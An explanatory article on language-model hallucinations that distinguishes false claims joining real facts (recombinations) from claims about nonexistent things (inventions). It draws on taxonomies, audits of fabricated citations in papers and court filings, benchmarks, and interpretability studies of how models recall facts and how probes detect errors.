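# When language models join real facts into false claims: how recombination differs from invention

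## What does it mean to join real facts into a false claim?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and in the process it picks up many facts that it can later use to answer questions. It also produces fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. The term covers quite different kinds of errors.

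An *invention* is a false claim that names something that does not exist, such as a scientific paper nobody wrote. A *recombination* is a false claim that connects real entities, dates or events in a way that isn't true, such as crediting a real prize to a real person who didn't win it. Neither term is standard in the field, which has many overlapping ones. Checking that each part of a claim exists will catch an invention but not a recombination, whose parts are all real. It is harder to tell whether the two errors also arise differently inside the model.

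### One example and some arithmetic

Researchers usually write a fact as a *triple* of subject, relation and object, such as (Marie Curie, born in, Warsaw). Curie won two Nobel Prizes. The physics page on the Nobel Prize website, *Marie Curie*, credits her with a quarter of the 1903 prize, and the site's chemistry page, also titled *Marie Curie*, with the whole of the 1911 prize. So two triples are true:

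- (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Physics 1903)
- (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1911)

The claim (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1903) is a recombination because Curie and the prize are both real and only the relation between them is false. Svante Arrhenius won that prize, as *The Nobel Prize in Chemistry 1903* records. The claim (Marie Curie, won, Nobel Prize in Mathematics 1903) is an invention because there has never been a Nobel Prize in mathematics.

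A model could produce the same false chemistry claim in more than one way. It might have combined two facts about Curie, taking the year from one and the field from the other, or it might have replaced Arrhenius with Curie in a fact about him.

Even a few real facts can be joined into many false claims. Suppose eight people each won exactly one prize and no two won the same one. There are 8 × 8 = 64 ways to pair a person with a prize, of which 8 are true and 56 false. For *n* people, there are *n* true pairings and *n*(*n* − 1) false ones, so a thousand people give 999,000 false pairings, or 999 for each true one. If field and year can vary separately, eight people, eight fields and eight years make 512 combinations, of which 504 are false. All 504 would pass a check that covered only whether each part exists. These counts show that knowing the parts is a small portion of knowing the facts,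 but they don't estimate how often models err, because models don't pair things at random.

### The forms a recombination takes

- **Wrong object.** A user asks for the capital of Saudi Arabia and the model answers Jeddah, an example from a survey by Alansari and Luqman (2025), *Large Language Models Hallucination*. Jeddah is a real Saudi city, but the capital is Riyadh.
- **Swapped roles.** The 1903 physics prize honoured the Curies' research on radiation phenomena that Henri Becquerel had discovered. "Becquerel did research on radiation phenomena that the Curies had discovered" keeps everybody and exchanges their parts.
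- **Merged identities.** Two people share a name, and the model gives one of them both careers.
- **Wrong date.** "Curie won her physics prize in 1911."
- **False order or false cause.** Curie moved to Paris to study, met Pierre Curie there and later shared the 1903 prize with him. "The 1903 prize allowed Curie to move to Paris" mentions only things that happened and gets their order backwards.

The forms overlap. "Curie won the 1903 chemistry prize" has the wrong object if the prize and its year count as one thing, and the wrong date if the year is a separate detail. A false causal link is also hard to write as a triple, because its subject and object are themselves facts. Someone who checked those facts separately would find both true.

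### How published taxonomies draw the line

The closest term to recombination in the literature is "amalgamated hallucination", which Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) use in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models* for a false statement that comes from combining true ones. In their opening example, a model asked for female researchers in deep learning names Yoshua Bengio, who is a deep learning researcher but a man. They stress that this happens even when the training text contains only true statements, so errors in that text can't be the whole explanation.

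Later authors adopted the term but changed its meaning. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) lists amalgamated hallucinations separately from fabricated entities and errors about time, but limits them to cases where a model wrongly combines several facts or conditions from a single prompt. This is narrower than recombination, which can occur without such a prompt, so some recombinations end up in the other categories. Cossio's example of an error about time, the claim that Haruki Murakami won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 2016, is a recombination because Murakami has never won the prize and changing the year would not make the claim true.

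*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025), a paper by three legal scholars on regulation, includes a type of error called "conflation of facts", in which a model blends information from different contexts so that it seems to belong together. The paper lists this separately from factual contradiction and factual fabrication. But its example of a contradiction, that Thomas Edison invented the telephone, also joins a real person to a real invention, so recombinations fall into both categories. The paper divides source errors more clearly, into citing a source that does not exist and attributing real material to the wrong source.

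*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) has the taxonomy closest to the distinction between recombination and invention, because the rules for its data include that distinction. A "fabricated entity" has no basis in the real world, such as the "Sapphire Lattice", an undersea crystal network that supposedly turns tropical water turquoise. A "factual recall error" gets a single fact wrong, as when a model names Barcelona as Lionel Messi's current club. A "factual inference error" involves several facts, for instance by confusing two periods or reversing cause and effect. The rules exclude anything made up from both kinds of factual error.

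Their fourth type, "fictional attribution", covers claims or quotations about real people and things when reliable sources can neither directly confirm nor refute them. This type is awkward because it includes both inventions and recombinations, so it seems best to divide it. A made-up quotation is an invention, since the quotation itself does not exist, while a false story about a real person that uses only real places and events is a recombination.

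The same paper offers an early hint that the distinction between recombination and invention matters. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model with 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), to find and classify errors. They scored it by F1, which combines the share of errors a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are right. It scored 81 out of 100 on fabricated entities and 70 on fictional attribution, but only 36 on recall errors and 27 on inference errors, many of which it passed as correct. This evidence is thin because each type had only 54 to 74 test cases, and GPT-4o wrote the errors on request before people checked and edited them. The model also lost some points by confusing recall errors with inference errors, which are both recombinations.

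Many taxonomies classify errors by something other than whether their parts are real. *HACK* (2025) reviews schemes based on the kind of fact, the context or the task, and itself classifies answers by whether they depart from what the model knows. The most recent proposal, *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026), classifies errors by what happens when someone asks again. If a rephrased question, a different instruction or a different sampling setting brings out the right answer, the error is a "semantic illusion". If none does, and the model never expresses doubt, it is a "confabulation". The claim about Curie's 1903 chemistry prize could be either, because the fact that all the parts of a sentence are real doesn't determine how the model would answer if asked differently.

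### Borderline cases

References to scientific papers show where the line gets hard to draw, since each is a bundle of parts that someone can check. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, classified 100 false citations that the company GPTZero had found in papers at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. Ansari judged 66 of them to be total fabrications and 27 to be mixtures of real and made-up elements, with a few oddities making up the rest. (One person did all the coding, and every citation received a second label as well as a first, so the shares are rough.)

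Some of the mixtures only recombine real details. One citation gives the title of a real paper but leaves out two of its authors, adds a researcher who did not write it, and moves it from one real conference to another. Other mixtures contain something that does not exist. A citation to "Nanda, N.", probably the researcher Neel Nanda, has a plausible 2023 title that matches no actual work. Because the paper does not exist, the claim is an invention even though it names a real researcher.

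A catalogue is a helpful picture here. Imagine every real thing as an entry and every true relation as a line between two entries. A recombination draws a line that should not be there between entries that are, while an invention requires an entry that is missing. The picture has its own difficulties:

- Real catalogues have gaps. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of references in computing education research, treated a reference without a match only as a candidate for fabrication, because the index might be incomplete or the formatting unusual.
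- Almost any false relation can pass for an event that never took place. Alansari and Luqman give "Sarah Collins travelled to the planet Mars" as a fabrication, though Mars is real. Curie's victory in chemistry in 1903 never took place either. What separates the cases is that somebody did win that prize, whereas nobody has travelled to Mars.
- Made-up things can get into the training text. Ansari traced one nonexistent computer vision paper to the reference list of an early version of another article. The model may have repeated a false reference it had learned, in which case it didn't make anything up.

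Where researchers draw the boundary also changes what they count. *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark for checking references, counts leaving out a single author as a type of hallucination. *Testing Our Foundations* counts a reference as hallucinated only if it has verifiably fabricated details and repeated searches fail to find a matching publication. A real title attached to real people who didn't write it can count under the first rule but probably not under the second, so error rates from the two aren't comparable.

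### Real parts do not show how an error arose

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of". A model that has learned nothing about any Brenda Johnston may still continue with "Portland". Portland is a real city, so if a real Brenda Johnston was born somewhere else, the sentence meets the definition of a recombination. But the model had no facts about her to combine. Its answer is a *guess*, which is a real but arbitrary answer given without relevant knowledge of the subject.

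When a model writes "Barack Obama was born in the city of Chicago", it very likely draws on the link between Obama and Chicago, which occur together in a great deal of training text. This error and the Portland one look alike in writing because both put a real city in the wrong place. Cheang and colleagues call the Chicago kind "associated" and the Portland kind "unassociated". They separate the two by intervening on the model, since the wording doesn't distinguish them.

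The form of the question also affects whether a wrong answer has real parts. When a prompt calls for a city, nearly every continuation the model has seen is a real city, and any four-digit year up to the present is a real year. Such questions leave little room for invention, whatever the model knows, unlike a request for a paper's title. A test made up of short questions about birthplaces and dates will therefore produce errors with real parts almost by construction, and many of those errors could be guesses.

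### How a model recalls a fact

To tell a guess from a true recombination, then, researchers have to look inside the model. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer makes two additions to each vector. *Attention* brings in information from earlier positions in the text. A small network, the *MLP*, works on each position separately. The vector for a word at a given layer is its *hidden state*, so that

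hidden state after a layer = hidden state before it + attention's contribution + the MLP's contribution.

After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state at the final position into a probability for each possible next token.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how this machinery gets from "Beats Music is owned by" to "Apple". They worked with GPT-2 and GPT-J, open models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, and about 1,200 prompts for each. Their account has three steps:

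1. The early layers build up the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", the MLPs add many things the model has learned about the company.
2. The relation travels to the end of the prompt. Attention carries the information in "is owned by" to the final position.
3. The final position extracts the answer. In the upper layers, attention picks out of the built-up subject the attribute that fits the relation.

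The evidence comes from reading hidden states and from disabling parts of the model. The researchers converted each hidden state into a ranking of the vocabulary. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's top words included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark", and across subjects close to half of the top 50 words were related to the subject. That share fell by about 88% when they switched off a run of early MLPs, and by less than 30% when they switched off attention instead. When they stopped the final position from attending to the subject, the probability of the right answer dropped by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45% and had its effect in earlier layers, so they concluded that information about the relation reaches the final position before information about the subject.

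Where extraction occurred, the correct answer ranked only about 1,000th on average when read from the subject's hidden state, and the extraction step moved it to first. So the subject's state holds a lot of information at once, and the model has to select from it. For Curie, the state would presumably hold physics, chemistry, 1903 and 1911 together. A natural conjecture is that an error in selection would produce a recombination through the ordinary process of recall. Geva and colleagues looked only at prompts that the models answered correctly, and saw the extraction step in about 70% of them.

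Later research by Hernandez and collaborators, described in MIT's *Large language models use a surprisingly simple mechanism*, found that a simple linear function closely approximates the extraction step for some facts but not all. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments on 17 open models and reported four in detail, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT and Llama models matched the earlier account. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model derived from Qwen, the earliest attention layers contributed more to recall than the MLPs did.

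All of these experiments studied small models and predate the frontier models of 2026. This kind of tracing requires access to hidden states, which the makers of closed models do not give to the public. Today's largest models probably also have a step in which they select among a subject's attributes, but these experiments can't establish that they do.

### Probes and AUROC

Many researchers also look for signs of error in hidden states. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to detect one piece of information in those states. To build one for errors, researchers collect a model's answers, mark each as right or wrong, and save the hidden state behind it. In the simplest case, they then fit a weighted sum of the numbers in that state so that it is high for wrong answers and low for right ones. They test the probe on answers that were not used to fit it.

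The usual measure of a detector is *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer. Three errors and four correct answers make 12 pairs, so if the error has the higher score in 9 of them, the AUROC is 0.75. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. Because AUROC depends only on ranking, it requires no cut-off and does not change with how common errors are. That makes detectors easy to compare, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms a user would see.

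A high AUROC also doesn't show what a probe has picked up. A probe that responds to unfamiliar subjects would flag the error about Brenda Johnston and Portland but miss the one about Obama and Chicago, so its score would depend on which kind of error was more common in the test set. The detectors that Cheang and colleagues tried on Llama-3-8B, an open model from 2024, showed much the same pattern, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.93 on errors like the Portland one and 0.48 to 0.69 on errors like the Chicago one.

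## How do recombinations and inventions look in practice, and how common is each?

If a detector's score depends on the mix of errors in its test set, it matters what mix of errors models make in real use. That mix is hard to measure because nobody checks most of what chatbots write. The main exceptions are claims about living people, who sometimes look themselves up, and references in research papers and court filings, which other people can check against an index.

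### False accusations against living people

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, reported on trials for years. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how his articles would turn up. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester* explains that these descriptions were of defendants in cases he had covered.

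The man, the trials and his connection with them were real, and only his role was false, so this is a recombination with swapped roles. Copilot added that he had confessed in court and felt remorse, which may well describe one of the defendants. Because Copilot can search the web, the model may have confused the roles while reading his articles, not while recalling something from training.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. The answer correctly gave his home town and the number, sexes and ages of his children, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*. It also included the false claims that he had killed two of his sons and received a 21-year prison sentence, as the BBC reported in *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. The privacy group noyb, which describes the case in *AI hallucinations* (2025), filed a complaint against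 ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI.

In both cases, a model accused an innocent man of crimes. Bernklau's supposed crimes belonged to other people's trials, but nobody has traced Holmen's to a real case. Holmen's story is a recombination if the model took the murders from another source. If the model made them up, which seems the simpler explanation, the story is an invention that includes a real family. heise online called the cause completely unclear.

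Each error came to light because a man looked up his own name. When a model credits Marie Curie with the wrong prize, there is no such victim to report it, so news stories can show that recombinations happen and do harm, but not how often they happen.

### References in research papers

References are easier to count, because anyone can look up whether a work exists, who wrote it, and where and when it appeared.

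Some false references are almost pure recombinations. *Testing Our Foundations* found 30 false references in computing education papers. In one of them, the title, venue and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) belong to the same real paper. The listed authors are real and prominent in the field, but they did not write that paper and published nothing together in 2023.

Other references contain both errors. Ansari classified 100 false citations from NeurIPS 2025, two-thirds of which were total fabrications. A working identifier that belongs to a different paper was the main fault in 4 of the 100 and a secondary fault in another 29. A reader who follows the identifier sees a real paper and may look no further, even if the cited work does not exist.

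In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to check a much larger set of 2.2 million references, drawn from 56,381 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at eight conferences on AI and computer security. Assistants then checked by hand the 2,530 references whose titles the software could not match, and judged 739 invalid. Of these, 603 (82%) led to no work that anyone could find, and 136 (18%) gave wrong details for a real work.

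That 18% is probably far too low an estimate of recombination, because the software compared only titles. A reference passed if its title was close enough to a real one, regardless of the listed authors, so the computing education reference with the wrong authors would have passed. The 136 are mostly real papers with garbled titles. Some of the 739 also date from before chatbots were widely used, so people must have made those errors.

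The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, has the same limitation. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose to count only nonexistent titles, so their figures estimate inventions alone. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research archives, measured the share of titles they could not find anywhere, and subtracted the share from the years before chatbots to remove ordinary slips and gaps in the indexes. This left an estimated 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. By August of that year the rate was 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% in SSRN, which holds working papers in social science and law. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of 17,842 papers from language technology conferences, also began by matching titles.

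Hallucinated references can list real researchers as authors. Zhao and colleagues found that the names on these references were 22.2% less likely than usual to match a known researcher, so many of the names were invented too. The names that did match belonged to people with 68.8% more publications than researchers credited on comparable real references. Models seem to tend to credit made-up papers to famous researchers.

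For *GhostCite*, Xu and colleagues also asked 13 models, released between December 2024 and September 2025, to list references in 40 areas of computer science. About half of the 331,809 usable references were invalid. The invalid share ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 22% and GPT-5 at 51%. It also rose with the supposed year of publication, from 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025, a year for which the models had little training data. The task was artificial, because the models had to list 10, 20 or 30 references at a time whether or not they knew that many. The models are also more than a year old now.

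None of these figures separates wrong authors from wrong years. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) check each field of a reference. They collected 957 references that conference chairs had rejected as fabricated, 807 of them from submissions to ICLR 2026, another leading AI conference. The references that their software caught had an average of 2.24 kinds of error each. Most of these probably had more than one wrong detail, but we can't tell from an average whether a cited paper was invented or was a real one listed with the wrong authors and venue.

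### Court filings

American lawyers support an argument by citing earlier decisions, and a citation usually gives the case's name and a reference number that shows where to find it. Lawyers and people who represent themselves have filed many false ones. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort them into five kinds with examples from real filings. Four bear on the question here:

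- **A case that does not exist.** One litigant cited "Graham v. Nyquist (1974)". There is no such case, so this is an invention.
- **One case's name with another's number.** A lawyer cited *Tinch v. Video Industrial Services* with a number that belongs to *Dolberry v. Jakob*. This is a recombination.
- **A real case cited for something it does not say.** A lawyer cited *Blackwell v. Eskin* for a rule about proving defamation that the decision does not contain. If the rule is good law from some other case, this is a recombination. If no court ever laid it down, the rule is invented.
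- **A false quotation from a real case.** A litigant quoted words that do not appear in *Chambers v. NASCO*. The quotation is an invention, though its supposed source is real.

The fifth kind, a wrong page number, joins a real passage to the wrong place in the right case.

Liu and colleagues gave 92 legal drafting tasks to eight successive default ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with GPT-3.5 to 1.23% with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Citing more obscure cases doesn't by itself explain the rise, because GPT-4o cited the least-known cases and still had the lowest rate. The figures combine nonexistent cases with mismatched names, so they don't show which of these errors became more common. They also leave out real cases that a model cited for the wrong point.

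The French lawyer and data scientist Damien Charlotin keeps *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions that deal with hallucinated material, and records the kinds of error in each case. It had 1,522 cases at the end of May 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, according to Vaquill, a legal data company. The entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, lists 7 misrepresented authorities and 1 false quotation as well as 10 fabricated authorities. One of the fabricated cases was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) notes that there is a real but unrelated case called *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*. The model may have built the false name from the real one, though the likeness could also be chance.

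The counts below cover the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin had listed by 30 May 2026. They add up to more than 50 because some decisions fall into more than one category.

| What the court found | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Something fabricated, usually a case | 42 |
| A real authority misrepresented | 27 |
| A false quotation | 14 |
| No category recorded | 2 |

Fabrication was also the most common error in an older, larger count. Burton used the same database for *AI Hallucinations Dominate as the Key Challenge in Legal Cases*, a small personal project, and found nonexistent cases or citations in 91% of 342 American decisions up to October 2025.

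In the table, all but two of the decisions with a misrepresented authority also involved a fabrication, and only one involved misrepresentation alone. The two errors may occur together because the same careless use of a chatbot produces both. But a judge who has found one fake case also has good reason to read the rest of the brief closely, and a brief whose only errors are misdescriptions of real cases may never get that reading. Court records don't show which explanation is right because, as UNC Law Library observes, they include only the filers who got caught.

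In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, wrote that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements of law attached to real cases, and that fake cases are easier to recognise (quoted in Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). The May decisions don't show fake cases disappearing. These observations could both be true if more lawyers now check that a case exists but few read it.

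### Which errors a search brings out

Tests with planted errors avoid part of this problem, because the researchers know which errors are there. Liu and colleagues altered citations in excerpts from appeal briefs filed before 2022 and had several models check them using legal and web searches. All the models except the small Qwen3-8B found more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. They did as well on mismatched names, which are recombinations. The models varied much more on false quotations and misstated rulings. GPT-5 found 95% of the false quotations and 83% of the misstated rulings, while weaker models found only around half.

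The pattern is similar for references. Li and colleagues planted errors in real references and gave them to chatbots from the first half of 2026. Claude 4.7 Opus correctly identified 95% of the wrong years, 75% of the wrong titles and 55% of the wrong author lists. GPT-5.5 did better (99%, 91% and 89%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse (70%, 20% and 26%). All three identified wrong years more often than wrong titles or author lists, even though a wrong year is a false relation between two real things.

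A search can expose recombinations as well as inventions, because it reveals any error that the first matching record contradicts. If a model gives the wrong year for a real paper, a search for the paper shows the right year beside its title. But someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support a claim. Counts of errors found in real use therefore miss many of the recombinations that take reading to discover, and audits that compare only titles also miss those that a search would expose.

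A failed search can also make something real look invented. Liu and colleagues' test included 132 correct citations that could not be found in CourtListener, a free legal database. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 66% of them, and GPT-5 flagged 25%.

Boudourides (2026), in *Structural Hallucination in Large Language Models*, tries to measure false relations directly by comparing networks of concepts from models with networks from reference works. A text contains a false relation if, for example, it describes two publications accurately but wrongly implies that one was a reply to the other. The method is promising for recombination, but its "fabrication rate" does not measure invention, because it counts anything absent from the reference network. A word missing from the 1911 edition of Roget's *Thesaurus* may still be real. The rate of over 94% on the *Thesaurus* test therefore can't be compared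 with the figures for nonexistent papers or cases.

### Asking about things that do not exist

For inventions there is a cleaner way to measure. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PhantomBench*, asked models about 62,411 concepts that, as far as they could tell, do not exist. They made the names in two ways:

1. For the 36,901 terms, they replaced half the words in a real term with other words, some of them blends. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word combines parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule".
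2. For the 25,510 entities, they joined a common pattern to a rarer piece from the same category. "Methods in" and "Intelligent Human" gave a nonexistent conference, "Methods in Intelligent Human".

They then searched a text collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens for each name and dropped any that appeared. A few of the remaining names may still be real, since the collection has gaps and ends in 2023.

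The researchers asked whether each thing existed, what it meant, when it began or happened, and where. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each answer declined to go along with the question. The hallucination rate is the share of answers that did not decline. On the full benchmark it ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B, with Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1% and Mistral 7B at 33.9%. On a sample of about a thousand made-up entities, which also covered larger and closed models, the rates in per cent were:

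| Model | Does it exist? | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7 | 8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4 | 16 | 12 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 86 | 77 | 85 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning effort | 5 | 62 | 56 | 80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22 | 34 | 37 | 40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29 | 29 | 33 | 36 |

The most striking case is GPT-OSS, which was wrong only 5% of the time when the researchers asked whether a thing existed, but answered as if the thing were real 80% of the time when they asked where it was or took place. The model evidently had some basis for doubting that the thing existed, but did not use it when the question assumed that the thing was real. Larger models were not reliably better. On place questions about entities, the Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered as if the entity were real 4% of the time, compared with 36% for the one with 70 billion.

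A low rate is not always a good sign, because Llama 3.1 8B and the Qwen models also declined relatively often when the concept was real and common. When Jung and Gonen checked by hand 64 answers in which models declined, about one in six still included a false claim about something related.

These rates are not directly comparable with the counts of fake papers and cases, because there the model produced the nonexistent name itself, while here the user supplies it and the model does not flag it. The newest closed models in the test were Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, from 2025, so the rates for the frontier models of late 2026 could be quite different.

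The result most relevant to recombination comes from comparing nonexistent concepts with real ones. Jung and Gonen asked eight models the same questions about rare concepts, which appeared at most 15 times in the text collection, and common ones, which appeared at least 500 times. Across 64 settings (four types of question, two sets of concepts and eight models), the rate at which models declined to answer about nonexistent concepts had a correlation of 0.755 with the rate for rare concepts, but only 0.322 with the rate for common ones. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rates rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they have no linear relation.) The models also worded their refusals similarly for nonexistent and rare concepts, and noticeably differently for common ones.

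Part of the gap between the correlations may be an artefact, since several models seldom declined on common concepts, leaving little variation to compare. The 64 settings also reuse the same eight models. Still, the result suggests that the models responded more to how unfamiliar a name was than to whether the thing existed. If so, the same behaviour would produce an invention when the name is made up and a false statement about a real thing when the name is obscure. The false statement might look like a recombination even if the model was guessing.

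Jung and Gonen noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often recognised that the made-up names were fake, probably because the search found nothing. A search for a rare but real name does return results, and a model that knows little about the name can still go wrong.

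## Do the two errors come from different processes inside the model?

If models respond mainly to how familiar a name is, they may go wrong differently about famous people than about obscure ones. Cheang and colleagues tested this idea on two open models from 2024, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They separated errors that depend on what a model has learned about a person from errors that don't. This distinction is close to the one between recombination and invention, but not identical.

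### Sorting errors by how much they depend on the subject

The researchers took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and turned each into an unfinished sentence such as "The name of the father of Joe Biden is". The missing piece was always the name of a father, mother or spouse, or a date of birth. Their city examples, Obama "born in Chicago" and the unknown Brenda Johnston "born in Portland", illustrate the idea but don't come from the test.

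After each wrong answer, the researchers ran the model again and blocked attention from the end of the sentence to the person's name. This should change the model's predictions a lot if it had been using stored information about the person, and hardly at all if it had answered without any.

They measured the change with the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, which expresses how far apart two sets of probabilities are. Let P be the model's probabilities for the next token when it can use the name, Q its probabilities when it can't, and M the average of the two. Then

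JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / M(x)]

and the sum runs over all tokens x. The result is 0 if P and Q are identical and 1 if they have no token in common.

In a made-up example, a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 90% after Obama's name and 10% without it. If all other words count as one alternative, the divergence is 0.53. If "Portland" falls only from 10% to 8% without Johnston's name, the divergence is about 0.001.

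The researchers set the cut-off at the average divergence of the model's correct answers, assuming that a correct answer must depend on the subject. A wrong answer above the cut-off is an *associated hallucination*, and one below it is an *unassociated hallucination*. Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. Mistral gave 3,354, 1,284 and 7,655. About one in six of Llama's errors was associated, and about one in seven of Mistral's.

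### Associated errors resemble correct answers

Cheang and colleagues then compared the three groups at each step of recall, from building a representation of the subject to extracting the answer. They corrupted the hidden states of the person's name, blocked attention from the name to the end of the sentence, and corrupted the hidden states at the end. The interventions that disturbed correct answers the most also disturbed associated errors, but had much less effect on unassociated errors.

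The hidden states showed the same split. A hidden state's norm, or length as a vector, tends to be greater for names that appear often in training. In Llama, the norm for the subject's name was about the same before an associated error as before a correct answer, but about 5% smaller in the middle layers before an unassociated error.

The researchers measured how alike the hidden states within each group were at the end of the sentence, using cosine similarity (1 means two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated). All three groups scored about 0.9 in the early layers. By layer 25, correct answers and associated errors had both fallen to about 0.2, presumably because each state now contained information about a different person. Unassociated errors fell only to about 0.5 and formed a separate cluster, because their states still mostly reflected the wording of the question. On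 a standard measure of how well two groups separate, where 0 means they overlap, unassociated errors scored 0.40 against correct answers and associated errors scored 0.002.

The models' confidence followed the same pattern. For correct answers and associated errors, the models concentrated their probability on a few candidates. For unassociated errors, they spread it over many, such as a long list of possible names for somebody's father, so their output had higher entropy.

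Fame seems to explain much of this. The researchers grouped people by monthly views of their Wikipedia pages, and Llama's answers divided as follows:

| Llama's answer | Least-viewed people | Most-viewed people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 5% | 52% |
| Associated error | 1% | 14% |
| Unassociated error | 94% | 34% |

A model must be trained on a lot of text about a person before it can form a misleading association about them. Cheang and colleagues suggest that associated errors could make up a substantial share of the hallucinations people encounter in practice, since people mostly ask about well-known subjects. That may be true, but even for the most-viewed people, fewer than a third of Llama's errors were associated.

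### Detection and refusal training

This overlap would explain why detectors did much worse on Llama's associated errors. The table gives the AUROC for each of the five signals. The first three are probes that the researchers trained on 1,000 correct and 1,000 wrong answers, and the last two don't need access to hidden states.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 |
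| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Hidden state at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Mistral's scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.63 on associated errors and from 0.81 to 0.92 on unassociated ones. Asking the same question five times and checking whether the answers agreed did not solve the problem either. This method had an AUROC of about 0.62 on associated errors and 0.84 on unassociated ones.

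The difference would be large for a user. With a middling cut-off, the best Llama probe caught 87% of the unassociated errors and wrongly flagged about 8% of correct answers. For associated errors, it caught 60% and wrongly flagged 32% of correct answers.

The researchers also tried to train Llama to decline questions it would get wrong while keeping its correct answers. When they trained it on unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on associated errors, it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

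Of the other questions, the first of these models declined 28% of those that had led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly. It had learned to recognise guesses, but this did not help it separate associated errors from correct answers.

### How much of this follows from the method

In the first version of *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know* (2025), Cheang, Chan and colleagues concluded that models do not encode truthfulness in their hidden states. In the revised version, published in July 2026, they claim only that these states *mainly* reflect recall. The weaker claim is better supported, but the method poses problems for it too.

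Some of the results are partly circular. The researchers classed an error as associated if blocking attention to the name changed the prediction, so attention is bound to matter more for those errors, as they acknowledge. The clustering and the entropy are probably not independent either. If little information about a person reaches the end of the sentence, the states there will look alike and the prediction will be vague. This objection applies much less to the findings about norms and popularity, because the sorting used neither.

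*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024) also offers support, using a method that did not sort errors by blocking attention. It divided the errors of three earlier models into failures to build up information about the subject in the early layers and failures to extract the right attribute later. In the extraction failures, the subject often had a much stronger association with the wrong answer than with the right one. In the early-layer failures, the subject had weak associations with both answers, and the model's predictions were less certain. This division looks a lot like the one between associated and unassociated errors.

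The cut-off is a more serious problem. An error counts as associated only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does. Many correct answers would fail that test, so a detector that treats weak dependence on the subject as a warning sign will tend to rate associated errors as safer than correct answers. This may explain why the probability of the answer scored 0.46 on Mistral, slightly worse than chance.

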